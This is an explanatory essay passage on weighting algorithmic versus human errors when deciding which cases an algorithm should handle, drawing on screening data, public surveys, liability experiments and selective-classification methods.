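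If mistakes are independent, the last readings in this plan each prevent about 0.025 errors, which is the value of μ. The middle group then moves from the algorithm to people gradually, rather than all at once at λ = 2. While the algorithm still handles most of the group, readings are plentiful and μ is small. As people take more of these cases, μ rises towards 0.025, and the last of them move only when λ reaches about 2.8.

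Data from Dutch breast screening show how much a second reading adds. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) followed 21 radiologists through their normal work. Individually, the radiologists flagged 236 of the 315 examinations they read from women with cancer, or 75%. After two radiologists had read each examination and settled their disagreements, the programme caught 210 of 256 cancers, or 82%. False alarms stayed at about 1.7% of examinations. At nearly 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that is one more cancer found for about every 1,800 second readings.

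Suppose a programme has enough staff to read each examination once. If it automates 10,000 low-risk examinations and uses the time to read 10,000 others a second time, it should find five or six more cancers among the others, perhaps more because those women have a higher risk. If radiologists would have missed one cancer in the automated group, then at λ = 3 the change is a net benefit as long as the algorithm misses no more than two. A programme that already reads everything twice would gain less, since a third reading probably adds less than a second.

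A planner may want to save money instead. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* compares the costs and health effects of several ways of using software in screening. In one, a radiologist reads every examination with the software's help. In another, the software alone reads examinations scored from 0 to 7 on a ten-point risk scale, and one radiologist reads the rest. The second saves about €21,000 more in screening costs but gains 3.6 fewer quality-adjusted life years (years of life, adjusted for health). It therefore saves about €5,800 for each such year lost, and health systems in rich countries usually pay much more to gain one. On these figures, lower screening costs don't justify taking the radiologist away from the low-risk examinations.

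In the same model, the result depends heavily on the price of readings. The researchers also considered a programme that could buy readings from an outside company at €4.80 per examination. At that price, introducing the software raised screening costs by about €32,000, although it still saved money overall once they counted the cost of treating cancer. Where expert time is cheap and plentiful, μ is low, and the case for automating has to depend on how it affects errors.

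### Missed cases and false alarms

So far each case has had a single error figure. To separate the two kinds of error, let $r$ be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed case. Write $g_M$ and $g_F$ for the algorithm's chances of a miss and a false alarm on a case, and $f_M$ and $f_F$ for people's. With a false alarm as the unit, the rule becomes

$$\lambda \, (r \, g_M + g_F) < \min_k \, [\, r \, f_M + f_F + \mu k \,],$$

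where the human chances depend on $k$ and μ is now in false alarms as well. A planner who minds a machine's misses more than its false alarms can replace λ with two separate weights, one for each term.

λ multiplies the costs of both kinds of algorithmic error listed earlier, so it doesn't affect the threshold for calling an image suspicious. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard principle of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost. If a woman has cancer with probability $p$, the expected cost is $\lambda r p$ for clearing her and $\lambda (1-p)$ for recalling her. The λ cancels, so the algorithm should clear her when $p$ is below $1/(1+r)$, or 4.8% when $r$ = 20.

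The weight λ does affect whether the algorithm should answer at all. Suppose leaving a case to people is as bad on average as 0.2 false alarms, counting people's errors and time. At λ = 1, the algorithm may clear cases with $p$ below 1% and recall those with $p$ above 80%, and people decide the rest. At λ = 10, the limits move to 0.1% and 98%.

Estimates of $r$ for breast screening vary widely. Van der Waal and colleagues calculated the effect of Dutch radiologists flagging more or fewer examinations. Flagging 5 more per 1,000 would find 0.14 more cancers, with about 35 false alarms for each one. Flagging 5 fewer would miss 0.27 more cancers and avoid about 18 false alarms for each one. If the present threshold reflects the programme's priorities, a missed cancer is as bad as 18 to 35 false alarms. Using similar reasoning on data from an American trial, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in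 *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, estimated 162, with a range of 66 to 227 under other assumptions. Both estimates assume that radiologists already use the best threshold, so they describe current practice and can't show that it is right.

The choice of $r$ can matter more than λ. Imagine 10,000 low-risk women. An algorithm clears them all and misses three cancers, while radiologists would miss one and raise 100 false alarms. Ignoring the readings saved, the break-even weight is

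$$\lambda^* = \frac{r \times 1 + 100}{r \times 3}.$$

With $r$ = 20 it is 2, so a planner could count the algorithm's misses almost twice as heavily as human misses and still automate. With $r$ = 162 it is 0.54, so even a planner who counts machine and human errors equally should leave these women to the radiologists.

An algorithm that also recalls women on its own causes some false alarms, so $g_F$ is no longer zero. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, cost-effectiveness depended most on the share of healthy women whom the software correctly cleared. Most women in screening are healthy, so a slightly higher false-alarm rate means many more recalls.

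Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, combined separate weights for two kinds of error with limits on human effort in one calculation. They divided suspicious bank account applications between an algorithm and nine fraud analysts, each with a limited caseload. They counted a missed fraud as about 17.5 wrongly rejected customers, and also tried 3.5 and 88. Across these settings, their method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They simulated the analysts, so the result shows that the calculation is workable but is little evidence about real fraud teams. They use λ for the ratio between the two kinds of error, and their costs don't depend on who made the error.

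*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to deciding when an algorithm may act. In the United States, hospitals receive offers of donated kidneys in order of patient priority, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys are never transplanted. Leaving that order can save a hard-to-place kidney, but it passes over higher-priority patients. The paper estimates the probability that a kidney would be accepted within the first 100 offers. It treats leaving the order needlessly as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in it, which gives a probability threshold of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. The system acts only when the whole range of uncertainty around its estimate falls on one side of that threshold.

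The system decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys in this way and passed on the other 6.5%. Some of its decisions were still wrong. Even where both of its models were sure of the same action, that action turned out wrong for about 15% of kidneys. If a kidney has a 90% chance of an early acceptance, keeping it in the order is clearly the better choice, but that choice will still fail one time in ten. A planner with a heavy λ would have to multiply all those failures by λ. The study can't show the break-even weight, because the kidneys that the system passed on went to a third model and not to people.

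### When the error rate is only close to zero

Suppose that the algorithm's error rate on the easy cases is a small number ε instead of zero. People misread 1% of these cases, so with no use for the spare readings the break-even weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{0.01}{\varepsilon}.$$

If each spare reading prevents 0.025 errors elsewhere, the numerator rises to 0.035.

| ε | Expected errors in 4,000 cases | Break-even weight, spare readings unused | Break-even weight, spare readings used |
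|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 100 | 350 |
| 0 | 0 | none | none |

The zero-error argument depends on whether $g$ is exactly zero. If it is, the planner doesn't have to choose a value for λ. If $g$ is small but positive, the planner does have to choose one, and people who disagree about λ may disagree about whether to automate the easy cases. A test on 4,000 cases can't distinguish between the last two rows of the table, because an algorithm with an error rate of 0.01% would make no errors on it about two times in three.

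The heavier the weight, the more harm a wrong estimate of $g$ does. Suppose a planner believes that ε is zero when it is 0.1%. At λ = 1, automating the easy group costs 4 instead of 0, but this is still far below the 40 for people, so automating remains the right choice. At λ = 100, it costs 400, ten times as much as leaving the group to people. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that if a system decides for itself when to hand a case over and misjudges its own accuracy by a constant amount in either direction, the expected cost rises with the size of the misjudgement.

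Even a true zero doesn't answer every objection to automation. Of the two reasons that Raghu and colleagues gave for a higher weight, the difficulty of correcting errors matters only when there are errors, but a preference for human output could just as well apply to correct answers. The Singapore study describes a preference of this kind, since people surveyed about screening favoured software that assists a doctor over software that works alone. A planner who shares that preference should add a fixed charge δ to every automated case, which changes the left-hand side of the rule to

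$$\delta + \lambda g(x).$$

δ still applies when $g(x)$ is zero, so a large enough δ can rule out automation even for a perfect algorithm. In the example, keeping people on the easy cases would require a δ above 0.01 errors per case if the spare readings have no use, and above 0.035 if they do. The planner would have to be willing to accept at least one extra error for every 100 easy cases in order to have a person decide them, or three to four if the doctors could put the spare readings to use.

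## Should an algorithm's error count for more than a person's?

The calculations so far work for any λ, but they don't show whether a planner should choose 3 rather than 1 or 0.5. If an algorithm's mistakes do more harm than a person's, that justifies a heavier weight. If people merely resent them more, the resentment explains why planners use a heavier weight, but it justifies one only if the resentment itself does harm or people still endorse it once they know how many extra errors the heavier weight causes.

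### The case for equal weight

A woman whose cancer goes unnoticed is just as ill whether a radiologist or a program cleared her mammogram. The safety engineer Koopman similarly argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that deciding which driver was to blame for a crash doesn't change the fact that someone died. He is criticizing companies that discount crashes their self-driving cars didn't cause, but his point applies equally to a planner who discounts doctors' errors.

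With a weight above 1, some patients will also have their images read by radiologists who are more likely than the software to misread them, and the planner should give those patients a reason for the extra risk.

Insisting on much safer machines also leads to more deaths while everyone waits for them. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that allowing self-driving cars on the roads once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Part of that gain comes from the cars improving faster with experience, and all of it depends on people being willing to ride in them.

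The argument for equal weight covers only the immediate harm to the person whose case was decided wrongly. A planner who wants a different weight has to justify it on other grounds, such as what happens after the error or how it affects other people.

### Reasons for a heavier weight

A planner can put a number on Raghu and colleagues' concern that automation may make errors harder to notice and correct. Let $c_h$ be the share of human errors that somebody catches before they do harm, and $c_a$ the same share for algorithmic errors. If an error caught in time does no harm, the weight is

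$$\lambda = \frac{1-c_a}{1-c_h}.$$

In the Dutch screening data of van der Waal and colleagues, a second reading and a discussion cut the share of missed cancers from 25% to 18%, a reduction of about 28%. If nobody rechecks the cases an algorithm clears, $c_a$ is zero and λ is 1/0.72, or about 1.4. On this basis, a weight of 10 would require people to catch 90% of each other's errors.

A person who sees the algorithm's answer isn't always a reliable check on it either. *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2023) describes an experiment in which some radiologists who saw a wrong AI reading made errors on images they had read correctly without it. They agreed with the software more often if they knew that its reading would stay in the patient's file. These count as human errors in the planner's sum because a person made the decision. Moving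 cases from the algorithm to people who use the same software may therefore leave some of its errors in place but count them as human.

A single flaw in an algorithm can also affect every case it decides. Two of the Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* worried about this, and contrasted it with the limited damage from one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day. The planner's sum already includes each repeated error, but it is the same whether the errors are scattered or clustered. Suppose radiologists misread 1% of 10,000 images independently, so they nearly always make between 70 and 130 errors. Suppose that software has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it misread all 10,000, and otherwise makes no errors. The average is 100 errors either way, but only the software could leave a hospital with 10,000 patients to recall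 at once. Raising λ is a clumsy response, because it penalises scattered errors as much as clustered ones. A more direct response is to limit how many cases the software may decide before someone checks the results.

Koopman objects to any single weighted total. He imagines that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject this, with good reason, and proposes separate limits, including one against a substantial rise in risk for any identifiable group. Such limits have a drawback too, since rejecting these imaginary cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Still, if software does badly on one group of patients, a limit for that group protects them, whereas a higher λ would penalise the software even where it does well.

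Another worry is that nobody will answer for a machine's mistake. In a Danish survey by Ploug et al. (2021), the most important condition for using AI in health care was that physicians remain ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. No physician decides the cases in an automated set. But patients can still hold someone to account. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% of survey respondents would hold the hospital accountable for a wrong diagnosis, 70% the radiologist and 55% the developer. A hospital can meet this objection by naming a doctor responsible for the automated set. Raising λ wouldn't, because there would still be nobody to answer for the cases that stay automated.

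Some organisations may weigh errors by what they would cost in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share of participants who sided with the patient was:

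- 56% when the case did not mention AI
- 50% when the AI had missed the bleeding too
- nearly 75% when the AI had found it

When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the abnormality, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share who found the radiologist at fault from a half to a third. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI always flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the alert.

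These experiments can't be used to set a value for λ, because a radiologist had read the scan in every version. They do suggest that AI makes some human errors more expensive, since jurors were harsher on a radiologist who overruled a correct alert than on one who worked without AI. A hospital that weighed errors only by its legal exposure would have to give those human errors more weight, which lowers λ. Legal exposure is also a poor measure of harm, because compensation costs the hospital money but doesn't make the patient's injury any worse.

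Machine errors may do more harm than human errors by destroying trust. Shariff and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% between October 2017 and April 2018, a period that included widely reported fatal crashes. Trust in screening could fall in the same way. Suppose news of a cancer missed by software led 500 women to skip an appointment. In a programme that finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, three more cancers would go unfound, making four in total, so λ would be 4 if a radiologist's miss led nobody to skip. This is a good reason for a heavier weight, but a planner should calculate it from attendance records rather than guess at public feeling.

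### Reasons for a lighter weight

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he co-wrote. In one, researchers spent months sending invented résumés to employers and found that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by 50%. The other examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It measured sickness by past spending, so it underestimated the needs of black patients, on whom society spends less than on equally sick white patients. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who got extra help.

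Finding the program's bias took only a statistical analysis of its outputs. The researchers and the manufacturer then each built a corrected prototype. The researchers had no comparable way to correct the hiring managers, or even to show which firms were at fault. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* that an algorithm is easier to examine because it has to be much more specific than a human decision-maker usually is. People may also be more willing to see bias in an algorithm. Callahan (2024), in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?*, reports research by Carey Morewedge in which people recognised more of their biases in an algorithm's decisions than in their own decisions.

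If each algorithmic error leads on average to a correction that prevents $s$ later errors, it adds a net $1-s$ errors. With $s$ = 0.3, and no such benefit from human errors, λ would be 0.7. But $s$ is zero if nobody looks for errors or acts on them. Mullainathan said the benefit depends on proper regulation, with stored data and trained auditors, which he said the United States did not have. The biased program had affected roughly 100 million people. Software doesn't correct itself. Most approved medical AI in the United States is locked, so it gives the same answer to the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

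A colleague may catch a single misread image that would go unnoticed among automated cases, but a pattern of errors across thousands of decisions is easier to find in software than in a group of people. A planner who regularly audits the automated cases therefore has less reason to weight algorithmic errors heavily than one who doesn't.

### Counting the same harm twice

Many of these reasons affect parts of the calculation other than λ, and a planner who enters them in both places will overstate the harm. Suppose software would miss 100 cancers, each discovered after two years, and radiologists would miss 300, each discovered after one. If the planner measures harm in years of delay, the software causes 200 and the radiologists cause 300, so the software is the better choice. If the planner also sets λ = 2 because the software's errors are harder to notice, the comparison becomes 400 against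 300 and the planner chooses the radiologists. Counting the slow discovery of the software's misses twice would therefore add a total of 100 years of delay for patients.

The same goes for catching errors. The weight of 1.4 from the Dutch figures is right only if the human error rate is a single radiologist's. If the planner uses the programme's final rate of 18%, the second reading has already lowered the human error rate and should not also raise λ. Likewise, a fault that makes software misread 500 images already counts as 500 errors. Distrust of the software's test results is a reason to use a higher estimate of $g$, the algorithm's error. A general preference for human judgement belongs in the fixed charge δ. λ should include only harm that no other term covers.

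### What people say they would accept

In the Swedish interviews, women were much more tolerant of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of software that did, because they felt that it is human to make mistakes. Several surveys have tried to measure such attitudes. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) posted questionnaires in spring 2025 to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 other adults across Sweden. Replies came from 45% of the doctors and 31% of the other adults. The questionnaire described three tasks: assessing chest pain, assessing a sore throat, and spotting a heart attack on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, it stated how well humans perform and asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or to refer needlessly. Both groups wanted the AI to make fewer errors than humans in all three tasks.

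Lenskjold and colleagues polled the radiology department of a Copenhagen hospital in February 2022, after new software for diagnosing arthritis in knee X-rays misread its first patient's X-ray. They asked how often staff may make mistakes on this task, and then how often AI may. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked people in South Korea and China whether they would accept various risks of dying on the roads. They asked half of the respondents about human drivers and half about self-driving cars.

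| Who answered | Type of error | Rate for humans | Rate they would accept from a machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish doctors | Missed emergency (chest pain) | 16%, actual | 5% | 3.2 |
| Swedish public | Missed emergency (chest pain) | 16%, actual | 0% | none |
| Both Swedish groups | Needless referral (chest pain) | 66%, actual | 50% | 1.3 |
| Danish radiology staff | Wrong reading of a knee X-ray | 11.3%, acceptable | 6.8% | 1.7 |
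| South Koreans | Road death, per million people a year | 10, acceptable | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | Road death, per million people a year | 2.1, acceptable | 0.5 | 4.2 |

The Danish ratio is fragile because it comes from only 44 people at one morning meeting, including secretaries. It leaves out a 45th, who would have accepted errors from people on 30% of X-rays and from AI on 80%. Including that person reduces the ratio to about 1.4. The limits were also stricter than actual performance. The software had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, and people had rates of 10% to 14%, so the limit of 11.3% would have ruled out some of the people too.

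The road figures show the same thing on a larger scale. Half of the South Koreans would accept human drivers only if the risk were about an eighth of what it actually is, and for half of those in China it would have to be about a ninetieth. People in both countries travel by road anyway, because the alternative is to stay at home.

Shariff and colleagues found a smaller gap in the United States. In an experiment with 1,925 people, participants said they would ride in a self-driving car only if it was safer than 79% of drivers, and with a human driver only if that person was safer than 68%. These demands are high partly because people overrate their own driving. In a separate national survey, the typical respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans. When the researchers told participants about this bias, the participants demanded less of human drivers but not significantly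 less of self-driving cars.

Some self-driving cars may already be as safe as people demanded. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), they had 81% fewer injury crashes, about a fifth of the human rate. Liu and colleagues' South Korean respondents wanted self-driving cars to be 4 times as safe as human drivers on injuries, and their Chinese respondents wanted 2.4 times. The comparison is uncertain because the crash data come from a different country than the survey answers, and Waymo's results varied between American cities.

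A better safety record may not change how people judge an autonomous vehicle's next crash. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that people will ask whether they would have avoided each crash themselves. On that test, a car that prevents ten crashes and causes one gets no credit for the ten. This would explain why a regulator might weight algorithmic errors more heavily, but it can't justify doing so, because the test ignores the people the car saved.

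Attitudes also depend on whose mistakes people have seen. In experiments on predicting students' performance, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it did better than a human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Seeing people err may have the opposite effect. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 64% of respondents thought AI would be more accurate than doctors and nurses at finding broken bones, compared with 86% of those whose child's fracture had been missed at first. Neither reaction is a good guide to λ, since a single mistake is little evidence of how often the algorithm or the doctor errs, or how much harm the errors do.

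The aversion to algorithms seems weaker when people have to weigh who decides against other things they want. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked ways of making decisions about their eye treatment, each with a different combination of features. They cared much less about whether a human or AI made the decision than about the error rate and whether the decision was checked, and they hardly minded whether a human or AI did the checking.

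### Why an acceptable error rate is not a weight

Survey respondents who name an acceptable error rate usually don't have to give anything up for it, so the ratios in the table can't simply be read as values of λ. The Swedish public, for example, wanted both no missed emergencies and fewer needless referrals. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Rasmus Arvidsson remarks that an AI that never misses a serious disease is easy to build, because it only has to declare everyone sick. A planner can't choose whatever error rate the public would like, and has to compare the software that exists with the people who are available.

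Even an answer that does compare the two can have several explanations. Suppose a person would accept automation only if the fixed charge and the weighted error together are no greater than the human error. The highest algorithmic error rate that this person would accept is then

$$g = \frac{f-\delta}{\lambda}.$$

The Swedish doctors' answer, with $f$ = 16% and $g$ = 5%, fits λ = 3.2 with no fixed penalty, but it fits λ = 1 equally well with a fixed penalty, δ, of 11 percentage points for having a machine decide. A planner can separate λ from δ by asking again with a different human error rate. If a doctor answers 5% when a nurse misses 16%, and 1% when a nurse misses 8%, then λ is (16 − 8)/(5 − 1) = 2 and δ is 6 points.

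Doubt about the stated error rate can distort the answer too. Liu and colleagues told students that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average human driver, and the students still found its risks less acceptable. Lower trust, not greater fear, accounted for the difference. If the students didn't believe the figure, their answers reflect a higher estimate of $g$, and better evidence of safety might change those answers.

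### How to ask for the weight

A more direct method is to ask how many human errors are worth one algorithmic error, using two programmes that automate the same share of cases, so that δ cancels out. In programme A, software misses 10 cancers and radiologists miss 20. In programme B, software misses 5 and radiologists miss $N$. The respondent says which value of $N$ makes the two equally bad, and the weight is

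$$\lambda = \frac{N-20}{5}.$$

An answer of 35 gives λ = 3. The planner should point out that programme B misses 40 cancers in total and programme A only 30, and ask whether the respondent still considers them equally bad. A respondent who says yes accepts ten more missed cancers overall in return for five fewer missed by the software. If the respondent changes the answer, they probably had not noticed the difference in totals.

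The planner can also vary the description one detail at a time. If $N$ falls from 35 to 25 once respondents learn that both kinds of miss are discovered equally soon, their weight reflected concern about late discovery. The planner can measure that delay and include it in the loss, leaving λ at 1.

With many respondents, it is easier to show each person several pairs of programmes and record which programme they choose from each pair. A statistical model can then estimate how strongly one more algorithmic error ($\beta_a$) and one more human error ($\beta_h$) count against a programme. λ is the ratio $\beta_a/\beta_h$. Ploug et al. used such choices to find out which features of medical AI matter most to the Danish public.

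Respondents will disagree about the weight, but a planner doesn't always have to settle on one value. In the invented task with 10,000 cases, the middle group had a break-even weight of 2 when spare readings had no other use. People should read those cases if every respondent's answer is between 3 and 8, and the algorithm should decide them if every answer is between 1 and 1.8. The planner needs a more exact value only when the answers fall on both sides of 2.

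## How are the cases without algorithmic errors found?

To look for a zero-error subset, a planner needs past cases that have reference answers and that the algorithm did not train on. Raghu and colleagues' procedure then works as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on every case and record its answer.
2. Give every case a triage score, without looking at the reference answer.
3. Rank the cases from most to least suitable for automation.
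4. Go down the ranking and count the algorithm's errors so far.
5. Stop just before the first error. The cases above it are the zero-error subset.

The table shows ten invented cases. The algorithm estimates the probability of disease as $m$ and outputs "disease" when $m$ is above 0.5. The triage score is $m(1-m)$, and low scores come first.

| Rank | $m$ | $m(1-m)$ | Algorithm's answer | Reference answer | Errors so far |
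|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | healthy | healthy | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.020 | disease | disease | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.029 | healthy | healthy | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.048 | healthy | healthy | 0 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.074 | disease | healthy | 1 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.090 | healthy | healthy | 1 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.128 | healthy | healthy | 1 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.188 | disease | disease | 1 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.228 | healthy | disease | 2 |
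| 10 | 0.55 | 0.248 | disease | healthy | 3 |

The first error is at rank 5, so the zero-error subset has four cases and a coverage of 40%.

Researchers usually plot this as a curve, with coverage along the bottom and errors up the side. Raghu and colleagues divided the errors by the number of all cases. In this example, their curve would stay at zero up to 40% coverage, then rise to 10% and later to 30%. Others divide by the number of automated cases and call the result risk. Risk is 20% at half coverage, falls to 12.5% at 80% coverage and ends at 30%. Both curves rise above zero at the same point, but risk can fall again after an error, so low risk at high coverage doesn't mean the top of the ranking is free of errors.

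The size of the subset depends on both the algorithm and the ranking. The algorithm is right on seven of the ten cases, so a perfect ranking would put those seven first and reach 70% coverage without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real rankings with this ideal. In the retinopathy study, the algorithm was right on 96% of photographs, but the better of the two rankings reached its first error at 44% coverage. More than half of the photographs the algorithm got right were ranked below that point.

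### Ways to score a case

The score $m(1-m)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $m$. It is highest when $m$ is 0.5 and falls to zero when $m$ is 0 or 1. The algorithm already produces $m$, so nothing else needs to be estimated to compute the score.

However, $m(1-m)$ suits only an algorithm that changes its answer at $m$ = 0.5. An algorithm with the 4.8% recall threshold calculated earlier would recall a woman with $m$ = 0.06, and if $m$ is accurate, 94% of such recalls are false alarms. Yet her $m(1-m)$ of only 0.056 would put her fifth in the table. A better score is the probability that the algorithm's actual answer is wrong, which is $1-m$ for a recall and $m$ for an all-clear.

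Neither score can detect an error like the one at rank 5, where the algorithm is confident and wrong. A second model might, if such errors share a feature, such as a blurred image. Raghu and colleagues trained two small neural networks on the numbers that the diagnostic network computes from a photograph before it gives a grade. One predicted whether the diagnostic network would disagree with the doctors' grades, and the other predicted whether the doctors would disagree among themselves. If such a model moved the case at rank 5 below the one at rank 8, the zero-error subset would grow from four cases to seven without any change in the algorithm's answers.

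Training a second model requires examples of the algorithm's errors, and a good algorithm makes few. At an error rate of 4%, 10,000 past cases contain only 400 errors. The past cases should come from outside the algorithm's training data, because the algorithm makes unusually few mistakes on cases it was trained on. Disagreement among doctors is also an imperfect substitute for human error, because a photograph that every doctor misreads in the same way looks easy.

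Ranking cases by $f - \lambda g$ requires an estimate of human error as well. Alves and colleagues needed only one past decision per case to estimate it. They trained a single model for the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input.

Ranking cases partly by the estimate of human error can make a zero-error subset harder to find, because cases that people often misread move up the ranking even if the algorithm sometimes misreads them too. A planner who wants the largest zero-error subset should rank by $g$ alone, then use $f$ to work out what automating the subset would gain.

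### What recalibration repairs

Neural networks often produce probabilities that are too extreme. Training raises the probability a network assigns to the correct answer, and a large network can eventually get almost every training case right. Further training then pushes its probabilities closer to 0 and 1 without making it much more accurate on new cases, so it may assign 99% to answers that are right 90% of the time.

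To recalibrate a network, researchers compare its confidence on cases outside its training data with how often it was right, and fit a curve that converts one into the other. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this doesn't improve the ranking if the curve always rises. Suppose recalibration lowers the confidence at rank 5 from 92% to 80%, and at rank 6 from 90% to 78%. The new figures may be more accurate, but the error is still at rank 5 and the zero-error subset still has four cases.

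A planner can find the first error in a ranking with a badly calibrated score, as long as the score orders the cases well. Recalibration helps when the planner compares the algorithm with people, because that comparison requires an accurate estimate of $g$.

The most common calibration method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This never changes how cases rank by confidence when there are two possible answers, and changes the ranking slightly when there are more. Another method, histogram binning, gives the same probability to all scores within a range. That can make the ranking worse, because the order of tied cases is arbitrary.

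Rabanser and Papernot tested several methods on small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but hardly brought the ranking closer to the ideal. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order of the photographs. They also suggest checking any ranking by training a second model to predict the algorithm's errors. If the second model can't predict them better than the algorithm's own confidence does, reordering the cases would probably help little.

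### When can anyone guarantee zero errors?

A test can show that an algorithm made no errors on some past cases. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) examines when a system is certain to make no errors on new cases. The method starts with a set of candidate rules and discards every rule that gets any training case wrong. The system then answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree.

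Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood marker is above some unknown threshold. In the training data, patients with readings of 2, 3 and 5 are healthy, and patients with readings of 8 and 9 are ill. Any threshold between 5 and 8 fits this data. All of these thresholds classify a new patient with a reading of 4 as healthy and one with 8.5 as ill, so the system classifies both patients itself. Some of the thresholds classify a patient with a reading of 6 as healthy and others as ill, so the system refers that patient to a doctor.

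The system's answers must be right, because the true threshold is one of those that remain. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other method with the same certainty can answer more cases. A system that answered at a reading of 6 could be wrong, because the true threshold could still lie on either side of 6.

They then calculated how many cases such a system can answer. With $K$ candidate rules and $n$ training cases, drawn at random from the same population as the new cases, there is at least a 95% probability that

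$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{0.69K + 3}{n}.$$

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 training cases, this guarantees 93% coverage. With 10,000 rules it guarantees 31%, and with 20,000 no coverage.

A neural network can represent far more rules than that. When the number of rules is infinite, coverage can be zero, even if the rules are just straight lines that separate two kinds of points on a page. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed this with points on two arcs that bulge towards each other. Wherever a new point falls on an arc, some line fits all the training points but puts the new one on the wrong side, so the rules never all agree on it. This is a worst case, and if the points instead come from a mixture of bell curves, coverage approaches 100% as the training data grow.

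Zero errors are guaranteed only if one of the candidate rules is right about every case and every training label is correct. Random sampling matters only for coverage. In medicine, a planner can rarely be sure that all the labels are correct, because even a panel of doctors can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

A single wrong label can break the guarantee. Suppose the true threshold is 7, but somebody recorded the healthy patient with a reading of 5 as ill. Only thresholds between 3 and 5 now fit, and they all classify a healthy patient with a reading of 6 as ill, so they agree on a wrong answer. If the mislabeled patient were instead the one with a reading of 2, no threshold would fit.

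El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, proved a weaker guarantee for noisy data, that the system can match the best rule in the set on the cases it answers. But that rule may still make errors on those cases, and finding it is computationally hard. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) avoids zero coverage by training a selector on the mistakes of one reasonably accurate model. This method is close to that of Raghu and colleagues, and it no longer guarantees zero errors.

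A planner could imitate the 2010 method by automating only the cases on which five separately trained networks agree. This may rank the cases well, but five networks are a tiny sample of the networks that would fit the training data, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that their answer is correct.

### Training the algorithm and the hand-over rule together

An algorithm that will decide only some of the cases may do better if its training concentrates on those. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method of this kind, which they called learning to defer. They trained the algorithm and the hand-over rule together to minimise

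$$\sum \left[ (1-d)\,\ell_a + d\,(\ell_h + \gamma) \right],$$

where $d$ is 1 for a case that goes to a person and 0 otherwise, $\ell_a$ and $\ell_h$ are the algorithm's and the person's losses on the case, and γ is a charge for using a person. If people's loss is the same on every case, this becomes Chow's problem, with a fixed cost for each rejection.

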